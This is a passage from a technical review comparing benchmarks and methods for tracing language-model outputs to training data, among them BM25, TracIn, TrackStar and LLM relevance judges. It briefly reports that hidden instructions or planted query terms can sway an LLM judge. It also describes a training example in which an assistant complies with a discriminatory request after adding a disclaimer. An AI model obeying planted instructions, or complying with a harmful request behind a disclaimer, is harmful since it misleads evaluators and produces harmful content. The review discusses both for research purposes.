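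They do not help when the rates differ between methods. If the judge accepts the second method's wrong results more often, so that $f$ is 0.4 for that method alone, that method scores 0.46 and wins.

The invented table can show the same thing if we replace judge B with judge C, who tends to accept documents that share words with the query. C disagrees with A on only four documents, rejecting 3 and 4, which support the answer in different words, and accepting 13 and 14, which repeat the query's words without supporting the answer. The precision scores become 0.4 for the gradient method, 0.6 for the embedding method and 0.8 for BM25, the reverse of their order under A.

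| Compared with judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a different label | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Overlap | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Kendall's tau between rankings of methods | 1 | -1 |

Although C scores better on every label statistic, it is the worse judge for comparing methods. Before trusting a judge, benchmark builders should have people label a sample of each method's results and estimate $s$ and $f$ for each method, because a single kappa for the whole pool can hide differences in $s$ and $f$ between methods.

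Real evaluations contain errors of both kinds. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites an evaluation of searches for legal evidence, run with heavy human involvement, in which correcting the assessors' mistakes greatly changed the systems' relative scores. It also cites simulations in which lenient judges disrupted the rankings but strict judges left them stable. One likely reason is that non-relevant documents far outnumber relevant ones, so a lenient judge has many more chances to be wrong.

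In tests by Parry and colleagues, the results of systems built on large language models changed the most when the labels changed. Several of these systems had learned from models that researchers picked for their scores on the same collection, which may have fitted them to the original assessors' opinions. The team also ranked passages by its own annotators' labels and scored those rankings against the official labels, as it would a search system's. Averaging two annotators' labels gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81. The best published systems reach between 0.78 and 0.80, so further gains against the official labels may reflect the original assessors' habits more than better search.

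### Language models as judges

Attribution and interpretability researchers now use language models to grade retrieved documents, choose training data to remove, and score explanations of a model's features. Most of the evidence about such judges comes from search, where their judgments can be compared with official human labels.

The evidence about language models resembles the evidence about people. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) had one model write rules for each relevance grade and another apply them to TREC passages. Across three collections, kappa with the human labels was only about 0.20 to 0.25 on four grades. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, tau between the rankings of systems based on the model's labels and the official rankings was 0.86, 0.92 and 0.85 for nDCG@10. This agreement was consistently weaker for single topics than for averages over topics, so such labels may be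 less reliable for explaining one particular output.

*Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) cites a tau of about 0.89 on a 2024 TREC track for UMBRELA, an open-source judge built on GPT-4o. That is close to the 0.897 that Parry and colleagues obtained with people. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, in which a language model writes short programs for each topic and the programs then grade the whole pool without a model call per document. Ranking the Deep Learning track's official submissions by the programs' labels gave a tau of 0.87 to 0.94, at a one-time cost of \$0.17 to \$0.49 per topic. The programs rely on matching words and phrases, simple parsing and statistics about the pool. That may be enough for ranking search engines, but anyone benchmarking BM25 against gradient methods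 would first have to check that such a judge does not behave like judge C.

Tau can also be high when there is a serious error at the top of the ranking, where the winner is chosen. For the same 2024 track, a Waterloo team deliberately built a submission by asking a language model to judge the pooled documents and then sorting them by its judgments. The submission ranked 5th under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under those of human assessors. Among 60 systems, a drop of 23 places would reverse 23 of the 1,770 pairs and lower tau by less than 0.03.

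Dewan and colleagues' results show a similar weakness at the top of individual result lists. On their newest collection, the rank correlation with the official ranking of systems was 0.96 for nDCG@10 but 0.34 for mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on the first relevant result. They attribute the low correlation to labels that cluster around the middle grades. An older, simpler prompt reached 0.90 with the same model and measure, so the weakness is not a fixed limit of language models.

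The most common objection to replacing human assessors is circularity, which the Waterloo submission illustrates. Any model that can judge relevance can also rank documents, so a benchmark may reward the methods that most resemble its judge. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) add in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* that small changes to the prompt can alter the labels. Agichtein and colleagues note that query terms planted in a document can sway a model's judgment, which is exactly judge C's fault, and that instructions hidden there can do the same.

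The errors of different models also aren't independent, so they wouldn't cancel out on average. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 language models to choose the better answer in each of about 50,000 pairs. On average, two models agreed on 74% of the pairs. When they chose different winners, they still usually agreed about which answer was clearer, more detailed or more specific, but they weighted these qualities differently. Each model's weights were stable from one half of the data to the other. The models compared answers, not search results, but if relevance judges behave similarly, changing the judge would shift the scores of whole families of methods together.

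### Adding a few human labels

A compromise is to let people judge the top of each list and a model judge the rest. Otero and Parapar tested this with existing TREC collections. They used human labels for the top three documents from each system and had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, label the rest down to rank ten. They then checked which differences between systems were statistically significant and compared the results with those from the full set of human labels. The table gives the Matthews correlation, which is 1 when all these decisions match and 0 when they match no better than chance.

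| Labels in the key | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, top three | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| With model labels, no examples in the prompt | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| With model labels, one relevant example | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| With model labels, three relevant examples | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

When the model was given no examples, its labels made the key worse than having no labels beyond the top three. Giving it one relevant document from the same topic reversed that on the two passage collections, but not on TREC-8, whose documents are much longer. On TREC-8, the human labels alone did best, and extra examples made the results worse, probably because they filled the model's prompt with text. Otero and Parapar get better results on long documents by having a model condense the examples into a short description of what counts as relevant.

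Other methods also gain from human labels on the same topic. Gienapp and colleagues trained a small classifier for each topic to imitate that topic's assessor, and found that gains levelled off after about 128 labels. Agichtein and colleagues' method needs fewer. When they gave the model that writes their grading programs 16 human labels per topic, the programs agreed with the official assessors more closely than classifiers trained on the same 16, on all seven collections tested. Human labels help because much of the disagreement between judges comes from how they read the query, as in the dysarthria example, and a few labels show which reading applies. For an attribution benchmark, the equivalent would be a few human decisions per fact about whether indirect statements count as support.

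### Scoring retrieved training examples in the LoRIF evaluation

Attribution research often has no human labels to check its judges against. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress the gradients that influence estimates require, so that a method can use more detailed ones. They compared this approach with an earlier method, LoGRA, on two language models and their fine-tuning data. For each model, they drew 1,000 queries and took the training example that each method ranked first for each query. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the examples from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (a nearly identical problem or task).

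| | OLMo-3-7B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, LoRIF | 3.04 | 2.91 |
| Mean score, LoGRA | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| LoRIF's example better | 35.1% | 40.8% |
| LoGRA's example better | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| Tie | 56.9% | 50.1% |
| Both retrieved the same example | 26.7% | 31.7% |

On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF won 351 of the 431 queries that did not end in a tie, far more than the roughly 216 expected by chance. Nearly half of the ties arose because the two methods had retrieved the same example. If those pairs received equal scores, the average gap on the remaining queries was about 0.75 points, rather than the 0.55 across all queries. The methods differed most at the bottom of the scale, where the judge rated 17.8% of LoRIF's examples completely irrelevant, compared with 31.7% of LoGRA's.

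The score measures how closely a training example resembles the query, which is the resemblance column in the Warsaw example. The judge saw up to 2,000 characters of each text and had no access to the model that had learned from them, so it could not tell whether an example had changed the model. The scale also does not measure whether the example supports the answer, since its top grade is for a near-identical task.

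Li and colleagues acknowledge this and provide a good test of how much it matters. They also judged RepSim, which retrieves examples whose internal representations in the model are similar to the query's. For comparison, they used the tail-patch score, which is how much the probability of the query's answer rises after the model is trained for one more step on the retrieved examples.

| Measured on OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | LoGRA | RepSim |
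|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean score | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Effect of one more training step (tail-patch, %) | 0.986 | 0.546 | 0.144 |

The judge ranked RepSim above LoGRA, but the extra training step had almost four times as much effect with LoGRA's examples as with RepSim's. The two rows are not fully comparable, because the judge saw only the first example and the training step used several. One more step on a finished model is also only a proxy for an example's effect during the original training. Still, the disagreement is in the direction we would expect from judge C, since a judge of similarity favors a similarity method. LoRIF leads on both measures, so its advantage over LoGRA does not depend on the judge alone.

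A judge who compared texts by topic would probably give a low score to one training example that someone auditing the data for safety would want to find. In it, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue, using a story set in the future as cover, and the assistant hesitates, adds a disclaimer and writes it. Both gradient methods ranked this example first for many queries, although the queries were about other topics, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse or a case of legal negligence. RepSim did not retrieve it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying.

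## Tracing a fact to sentences that state it: FTRACE and TrackStar

A benchmark needs no relevance judge if someone has already recorded which sentences state which facts. In 2022 Akyürek and colleagues used such records to build FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for tracing a language model's factual statements back to its training data. Its answer key lists the documents that support each fact. The researchers also wanted the model to have learned the fact from those documents, so they looked for facts a model did not know and taught it those facts themselves.

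### Teaching a model new facts

The researchers start with mT5-base, a pretrained language model with 580 million parameters. They prompt it to complete a statement of each fact, fine-tune it on sentences that state the facts, and prompt it again. They keep a fact if the right answer was missing from the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards. The answer key for that fact is the set of fine-tuning sentences that state it.

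FTRACE-TREX, one of FTRACE's two datasets, uses real facts from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts with semi-automatic annotations of the facts in each sentence. A fact links two names by a relation, as in "Mishal Husain works for the BBC". Each training example is a sentence with one of the names blanked out for the model to fill in. The queries are short template sentences, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". The dataset has 1.56 million training examples and 31,479 queries. A query has 83 supporting examples on average, counting different blanks in the same sentence separately. After fine-tuning, the model's top three guesses included the right answer for 47.4% of queries, up from 24.3%.

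FTRACE-SYNTH uses invented facts about 5,000 numbered entities. The facts are unrelated, so the model cannot infer one from the others. Each entity has four names, so entity 4 may appear as "entity-4", "4-entity", "entity-IV" or "IV-entity". Each of the 37 relations has two phrasings, such as "was born in" and "'s birth place is". Every training example states two facts, and every query has 62 supporting examples. The model answered none of the queries before fine-tuning and 81% of them afterwards.

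### A short list of candidates

Computing gradients for the whole training set was too slow. Scoring a few hundred examples took about 15 minutes per query, and at that rate scoring all 1.56 million would take more than a month. Akyürek and colleagues therefore had every method rank the same short list for each query. The list contained all the supporting examples, the top 100 BM25 results, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 random examples of any kind.

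This choice works against BM25. Its top 100 results are all on the list, so the wrong sentences it ranks highest count against it, and it gets the same score as it would on the full training set. Other methods are penalized only for wrong sentences that happen to be on the list. For example, if a gradient method would rank 500 wrong sentences above the first right one in the full training set, but none of the 500 is on the list, the right sentence comes first and the method gets a perfect score for that query. The scores of the gradient and embedding methods are therefore upper limits on what they would get on the full training set. The 100 examples with the same answer reduce the problem somewhat, because gradient methods tend to retrieve such examples.

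The upper limit can be far above a method's score on the full collection. When Chang and colleagues later tested the gradient method TRAK on similar data, its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.401 with 300 distractors per query and 0.001 on a full collection of 19.6 million sentences. So if BM25 wins on FTRACE, it would also win on the full training set, but a gradient method that wins on FTRACE might not.

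### BM25 beats methods that use the model

The gradient method in the FTRACE experiments was TracIn. One training step on an example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$. To a first approximation, the loss on a query $q$ then falls by

$$\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

TracIn adds up this product over several checkpoints (saved versions of the model). Akyürek and colleagues used three checkpoints and divided each gradient by its length so that examples with unusually large gradients would not dominate. They also rescaled the gradients to match the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates). They chose the layers that worked best for both TracIn and the embedding method, and ran BM25 with its default settings.

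The table gives averages over samples of 200 queries. MRR is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the first supporting sentence, so it is 1 if that sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Method | Real facts, MRR | Real facts, Recall@10 | Synthetic facts, MRR | Synthetic facts, Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.609 | 0.877 | 0.520 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 0.486 | 0.560 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
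| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 0.624 | 0.575 | – | – |
| Embeddings, fine-tuned model | 0.643 | 0.579 | 0.996 | 0.971 |
| TracIn and embeddings, pretrained model | 0.677 | 0.616 | – | – |
| Any example with the same answer | 0.145 | 0.103 | 0.365 | 0.304 |

On real sentences, BM25 had the highest MRR even though it did not use the model. Its advantage in recall was much smaller, and the combination of TracIn and embeddings scored slightly higher on that measure. BM25 was thus mainly better at ranking a supporting sentence first. For the query about Mishal Husain, its first two results supported the answer, though they were the same sentence with different names blanked out. TracIn also ranked that sentence first, but its next two results were about a Pakistani physicist and a Malaysian man who shared the surname Husain.

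On synthetic facts the order reversed, and TracIn did better than BM25. BM25 still usually put a supporting example near the top, probably because a few of the 62 examples happened to use the same forms of the names as the query. But only about half of BM25's top ten were correct, compared with nearly all of TracIn's. TracIn's figures are upper limits, so it might not win on all 3.19 million synthetic examples.

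BM25 has kept its lead on the real facts with newer models. Jiao and colleagues reran the test with 285 facts and about 5,000 irrelevant examples. With the model Pythia-1b, BM25 had an MRR of 0.680, and the best method that used the model reached 0.350.

### Two explanations and a gap in the key

Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the datasets. One is that the model may have partly learned the real facts before fine-tuning. Its original training data included all of Wikipedia, so an answer could already rank just below the top three guesses, and a small update would then be enough to move it to first place. When a model already predicts a sentence well, its gradients on that sentence are small, which gives a gradient method little signal. The researchers call this saturation.

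The results for different checkpoints fit that account. TracIn did better with checkpoints from early in the original training, when the model still had more to learn, than with checkpoints from the fine-tuning. But this is also a problem for the benchmark's premise that the fine-tuning taught the model the facts. The early checkpoints come from before the fine-tuning, so TracIn's success with them cannot depend on detecting what the model learned there, and may have come partly from measuring resemblance.

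The other explanation is that the queries share words with the supporting sentences. BM25 gets the answer as well as the question, so its query contains "Mishal", "Husain" and "BBC". T-REx's annotations mark where each of the two names occurs in a sentence, so a sentence in the key will usually contain the same words. The embedding method also worked best at the model's first layer, which is closest to the words, so much of its success may have come from word overlap too.

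*FASTTRACK* (2024) tested this explanation by automatically paraphrasing the FTRACE-TREX queries, and BM25's precision and recall dropped sharply. The synthetic dataset cannot be used to separate the two explanations, because it both removes prior knowledge and varies the wording.

The answer key for real facts is also incomplete, because T-REx mostly records direct statements. For example, a sentence saying Barack Obama was born in Honolulu would usually be missing from the key for his birth in Hawaii. A method that ranked this sentence first would lose credit even if the model had learned the fact from it. The synthetic facts avoid this problem because they don't allow such inferences, but that makes them less like the facts in ordinary text.

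### TrackStar and the tail-patch test

FTRACE assumes that the model learned a fact from the sentences that state it. Chang and colleagues checked this assumption on a much larger scale by scoring supporting and influential documents separately. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4, a web corpus of more than 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their gradient method, TrackStar, is cheap enough to score every passage. It turns the gradient of each passage or query $z$ into a shorter list of numbers,

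$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

and ranks passages by the cosine between $G(z)$ and $G(q)$. Here $V$ is the typical squared size of the gradient for each parameter, and dividing by its square root keeps a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. The random matrix $P$ compresses the gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536. The matrix $R$ stands in for the Hessian. Chang and colleagues estimated it partly from the test queries, which reduces the weight of anything the queries have in common. Without that step, many of the top results simply imitated the template of the question. Even in compressed form, the gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes.

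To measure influence, the team devised the tail-patch test. It starts from the finished model and takes one more training step on a single retrieved passage, with the same settings as in the original training. It then measures how much the probability of the query's answer has changed. The score is the average change over the top ten passages for each query, with every step starting again from the finished model:

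$$\text{tail-patch}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Big[p(a_q\mid q,\theta_{q,i})-p(a_q\mid q,\theta)\Big]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of queries, $a_q$ is the right answer to query $q$, $\theta$ are the parameters of the finished model, and $\theta_{q,i}$ are the parameters after a step on the $i$th passage. The test takes little compute. For the study's 5,415 facts, it needs about 54,000 steps per method, which together use no more text than 53 of the 187,000 batches in the original training.

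### Labelling the passages

Chang and colleagues ran their comparison on two collections. The first was the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in T-REx, which contain an average of 2.5 supporting sentences per fact. The model had trained on C4, not this collection, so the comparison shows which sentences support an answer or would affect it, but not where the model learned it.

The key included a sentence if both names and the relation were marked in it. Because many marks were missing, Chang and colleagues also accepted any sentence that contained both names and came from an abstract marked as stating the fact. They acknowledge that this rule slightly favours word matching, but without it the key would have missed many supporting sentences.

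The second collection was C4 itself, which has no such annotations. The team instead used an 11-billion-parameter T5 language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one text follows from another, to score how well each retrieved passage supported the query and its answer. A passage counted as supporting if it scored at least 0.50. On a standard test of such judgments, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.5 out of 100.

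The T5 model judged every method's results, so no method lost credit because its passages lay outside a pool. The model's mistakes could still favour one method, especially if it tended to accept passages that mention the right names without stating the fact. It evidently did not accept irrelevant text very often, because a plain product of gradients mostly retrieved long irrelevant passages and received credit for only 1.5% of facts.

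### Different winners on support and influence

Recall@10 in the table is the share of facts with at least one supporting passage in the top ten. Gecko is a text-embedding model.

| Method | T-REx, MRR | T-REx, Recall@10 | T-REx, tail-patch | C4, MRR | C4, Recall@10 | C4, tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
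| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | -0.02% | – | – | – |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |
| Sentences in the key | – | – | +0.52% | – | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding supporting passages, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect of BM25's on the model. In the last row, training on the sentences in the key, which are correct by definition, raised the probability of the answer less than training on the passages TrackStar retrieved. A method that reproduced the key perfectly would therefore have scored lower than TrackStar on influence.

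The result was similar when Chang and colleagues counted only the first passage instead of averaging over ten. TrackStar scored +1.90%, BM25 +0.81% and the sentences in the key +0.89%. Counting one passage removes a possible unfairness to BM25, because most facts have fewer than ten supporting sentences in T-REx and the rest of its ten passages must be ones that don't support the fact. With two other sets of question templates, BM25 and Gecko were still ahead on support and TrackStar was still ahead on influence.

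TrackStar's top results suggest how a passage can affect an answer without stating it. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage was about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. That passage could strengthen the pattern of naming places after people. For the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, and a reader could guess the answer from that. For the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, Addis Ababa, the top passage was about another Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. Across all of C4, 62% of TrackStar's top ten passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

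Supporting and influential documents are thus different targets, and a benchmark has to specify which of them it scores. BM25 is a good way to find a passage that states an answer, which is what someone needs to check whether the answer is true. But they need the influential passages to find out why a model gives that answer, or what to remove from its training data. FTRACE ranks methods only on support, so it penalises a gradient method for finding influential passages that don't state the fact.

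The two targets may move closer as models improve. TrackStar found more supporting sentences as Chang and colleagues made the model larger and trained it longer, and they suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. Even in the largest model, though, the sentences in the answer key had little more than half the effect of the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

### One late step and the original training

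The tail-patch test measures how a finished model responds to further training on a passage, which may differ from what the passage contributed during the original training. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) makes this distinction for any method that has only the final model. Further training can reveal the model's sensitivity to an example, but it cannot establish how much the example contributed. If the model learned a fact from a passage early on, training on that passage again may change little, and the passage would then get a low tail-patch score despite its earlier contribution.

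Chang and colleagues' results show signs of this. When they divided the T-REx queries by whether the model's own answer was correct, the scores were:

| Tail-patch on T-REx | Model answers correctly | Model answers incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the key | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25 | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |

The sentences in the key had less than half the effect of TrackStar's for facts that the model knew, but more than three quarters for facts that it did not know. Part of the gap between support and influence may therefore come from testing the model after it has learned the fact. The right-hand column shows what would correct the model rather than what explains its answers, because it gives the change in the probability of an answer that the model did not choose.

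The late step also differs from the original training in that the passage has the step to itself, whereas during training it shared the step with a large batch of others. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution* proposes a stricter test, in which researchers continue training the model with and without the example and compare the results. This separates the effect of the example from the effect of training for longer. The tail-patch test has no such control, although TRAK's score of -0.02% with almost entirely irrelevant sentences suggests that an extra step does little by itself.

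The test may also favor gradient methods. TracIn's formula approximates the effect of one training step, and TrackStar applies a refined version of it to the same finished model that the test then trains. This gives TrackStar a built-in advantage over BM25. If this advantage explained the whole result, the plain product of gradients should do best, since it is closest to the predicted effect of a step. But on T-REx it scored only +0.35%, and dividing the gradients by their length raised this to +0.65%. Chang and colleagues found the improvement surprising and concluded that dividing by length removes noise.

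Experiments that retrain the model provide better support for the tail-patch score. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* compares the score with full retraining and concludes that it is a meaningful and efficient measure. Li and colleagues found that it agreed closely with the linear datamodeling score, which tests an attribution method's predictions against models retrained on random subsets of the data. The exception was the similarity method RepSim, so the agreement may not extend to other methods that do not use gradients, such as BM25.

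Li and colleagues also used a variant of the test that takes one step on all the top passages together instead of a separate step on each. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also takes a single combined step, and records the change in the logarithm of the probability. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 51% count equally in Chang and colleagues' version, but on the logarithmic scale the first is about 35 times as large. Tail-patch scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

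On FTRACE-TREX, retraining experiments agree with the tail-patch test. In the *TRAK* experiment, removing the sentences TRAK chose before fine-tuning the model reduced accuracy far more than removing the sentences in the key, and Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with other gradient methods. Both experiments used a model with about 300 million parameters and repeated only its fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues could not repeat the pretraining of their 8-billion-parameter model for each set of passages, so at that scale their evidence for the gap comes only from the tail-patch test's single late step.

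## Invented facts and controlled wording: DATE-LM, FakeWiki and CATT

The FTRACE results don't show whether BM25 won because the queries shared words with the supporting sentences or because the gradient methods had faults. Three later benchmarks were designed to separate these explanations by controlling the wording of the training documents. DATE-LM (2025) swaps names, FakeWiki (May 2026) adds paraphrases and near-copies that lack the answer, and CATT (October 2026) changes one property of the training set at a time.

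### Swapped names in DATE-LM

DATE-LM covers three uses of attribution: choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. For fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues changed the answers in some training examples, though they describe this as paraphrasing. They chose 20 pairs of names, such as Microsoft and Google, and replaced the first name with the second in half of the training examples whose answer was the first name. A product that belonged to Microsoft, for example, now belongs to Google. The training set has 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated facts.

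The builders held some facts out of training. A held-out fact becomes a query if the model gives the swapped name for it in all five runs. The attribution method then has to find the training examples that support the false answer. Since no training example states the queried fact, the support has to come from other facts with the same swap, which should share fewer words with the query than FTRACE's supporting sentences did.

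In the table, LESS is a gradient method designed to choose fine-tuning data, and RepSim is again the method based on the model's internal representations.

| Method | Pythia 1B, Recall@50 | Pythia 1B, MRR | Llama 3.1 8B, Recall@50 | Llama 3.1 8B, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.771 | 0.313 | 0.826 |
| RepSim | 0.376 | 0.790 | 0.625 | 0.965 |
| Gradient product | 0.466 | 0.768 | 0.226 | 0.303 |
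| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.836 | 0.626 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.772 | 0.491 | 0.991 |

The cosine between gradients beat BM25 on both measures and both models. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier benchmarks had favoured word matching. But BM25's MRR on Pythia also rose, from 0.680 when they reran the FTRACE test to 0.771 here, while the best score for a method that uses the model rose from 0.350 to 0.836. The two tests use different facts and answer keys, so less word overlap may not be the only reason for the change. The Pythia results also rest on at most 25 queries, because Pythia gave the swapped name for only 9% of the roughly 275 facts the builders held out. On the larger model, RepSim did as well as the gradient cosine, so the swaps seem to have put word matching at a disadvantage, but not similarity methods in general.

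No method was best on all three tasks. For choosing pretraining data, the best result at the later of two checkpoints came from a classifier that detects educational text and doesn't use the model being trained. Its average accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.3% for both BM25 and the gradient cosine and 49.8% for random selection. For choosing fine-tuning data for maths problems, BM25 was best at 60.2%, but one of three random selections reached 60.1%.

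The easier version of the toxicity task hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The harder version adds distractors in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusals lowered RepSim's score from 0.989 to 0.585 and that of LESS from 0.627 to 0.372. The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. Gradient methods can therefore also rank safe examples highly because they resemble unsafe ones in topic and style.

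### Anti-documents in FakeWiki

FakeWiki is the benchmark that *DataDignity* introduces. Three language models wrote encyclopedia articles about people, places and ideas that do not exist, and 3,537 articles remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates and any title that seemed to be real. Each article has five questions with answers of at most five words. It also has three kinds of variant:

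- A paraphrase keeps the facts and changes the wording.
- A retro-generated document hides the five answers in an article on an unrelated subject, phrased so that a keyword search for the original wording should fail.
- An anti-document is the original article with as few edits as possible, made so that none of the five questions can be answered from it.

An anti-document has the right title, the right topic and most of the right words, so a method that only measures resemblance should rank it near the top, even though the answer key lists it as wrong. Paraphrases and retro-generated documents count as correct.

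The researchers trained nine existing language models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and variants for three more passes. They then asked the questions in five ways: plainly, with key words replaced by unrelated ones, inside a role-play, after irrelevant filler, and as an indirect hint such as a riddle. The attribution method receives the answer and can also use the question. It succeeds if a valid version of the source is among its top ten results.

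| Question | Best of 11 retrieval baselines | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Filler added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

SteerFuse combines text similarity with a signal from the language model's internal activity. The trained ranker is a small network that learns to place an answer close to the documents that support it.

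Unlike the baselines, the ranker had the advantage of training on answers drawn from 80% of the articles, with valid sources as positive examples and anti-documents among the negative ones. The test used the other 20%, but its anti-documents were made with the same instructions as those in the training set. A ranker could learn to spot signs of that editing, such as a vague phrase where an article would normally give a date, without learning to judge support in general. The 15-point lead therefore shows how much labelled training helps on this kind of test, but not that the ranker finds evidence inside the language model that ordinary retrieval misses.

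An ablation supports this reading. The researchers built versions of the ranker that used only text embeddings, only the language model's internal activity, or both. With the same training, the text-only version did best on plain and indirect questions, so the gain on those questions does not come from the model's internal activity. Internal activity did help when the question's words had been replaced, giving more than three times the recall of text alone.

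The baselines' scores are also hard to reconcile. SBERT, an embedding model that searched with the question and answer together, scored between 61 and 77 on plain questions for five of the language models but between 29 and 41 for the other four. BGE, another embedding model, scored about the same in both groups, so the four models' answers were probably not harder to trace. SteerFuse, which includes the same SBERT score, still reached 58 to 77 on those four. The researchers report that combining SteerFuse's two signals adds an average of only 2.0 points over the better one, and they call the internal signal weak on its own. SBERT therefore seems to have worked far better inside SteerFuse than as a baseline. SteerFuse beat the best baseline on plain questions by 8 points for the five models without this discrepancy and by 38 points for the other four.

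FakeWiki also can't show whether BM25 or gradients work better, because it includes neither. Its only word-matching baseline, MinHash, scored below 1 everywhere, but MinHash estimates the shared word sequences as a fraction of all those in the two texts combined. A five-word answer makes up at most about 1% of a 500-word article, even if the article contains it in full. BM25 doesn't have this problem with short queries.

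### One change at a time in CATT

CATT, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, comes closest to isolating a cause. Yu and colleagues fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, then vary the training set.

In the first task, Function Bindings, each fact describes a made-up function that returns the same value for every input, so f7 always returns v7. The function and value names are new entries in the model's vocabulary, so the model cannot have been trained on them before. A language model generated the training documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and include tutorials, test files, cheat sheets and other genres. A query such as "The output of f7(67) is" uses a phrase that the builders banned from these documents.

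The second task, Rule Routings, uses invented rules for sorting objects. For example, a suitcase might go to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise, whether or not it is torn, locked or heavy. Each document states the rule and gives eight worked cases. The query uses the word "valise", which doesn't appear in the training documents, and describes a combination of properties that none of the cases covers.

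Yu and colleagues vary the number of documents per fact, $N$, from 1 to 50 in Function Bindings and from 3 to 50 in Rule Routings. The minimum is higher for Rule Routings because the model hardly learns a rule from a single document. A third dataset adds one distractor to Function Bindings for every real document. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(41) is v7", that copies the form of the query and ends in the same value but describes a different function.

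The measure is recall in the top $N$ results (Recall@N). A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors, for any $N$. The table covers 50 functions. EK-FAC is the Hessian approximation that Grosse and colleagues used for their influence functions.

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
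| TRAK, less compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25, with distractors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, with distractors | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC, with distractors | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

On Rule Routings, BM25 again scored 1.00 throughout, while EK-FAC, the best gradient method, averaged 0.19.

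Much of TRAK's fall from 0.88 to 0.07 comes from compression. TRAK normally shortens each gradient, here from 130 million numbers to 4,000. When Yu and colleagues kept about 127,000, recall with 50 documents per fact was 0.51. The number of times the model sees each document also changes with redundancy. Every run without distractors lasts about 1,000 training steps, so the model sees each document 200 times when there is one per fact and only four times when there are 50.

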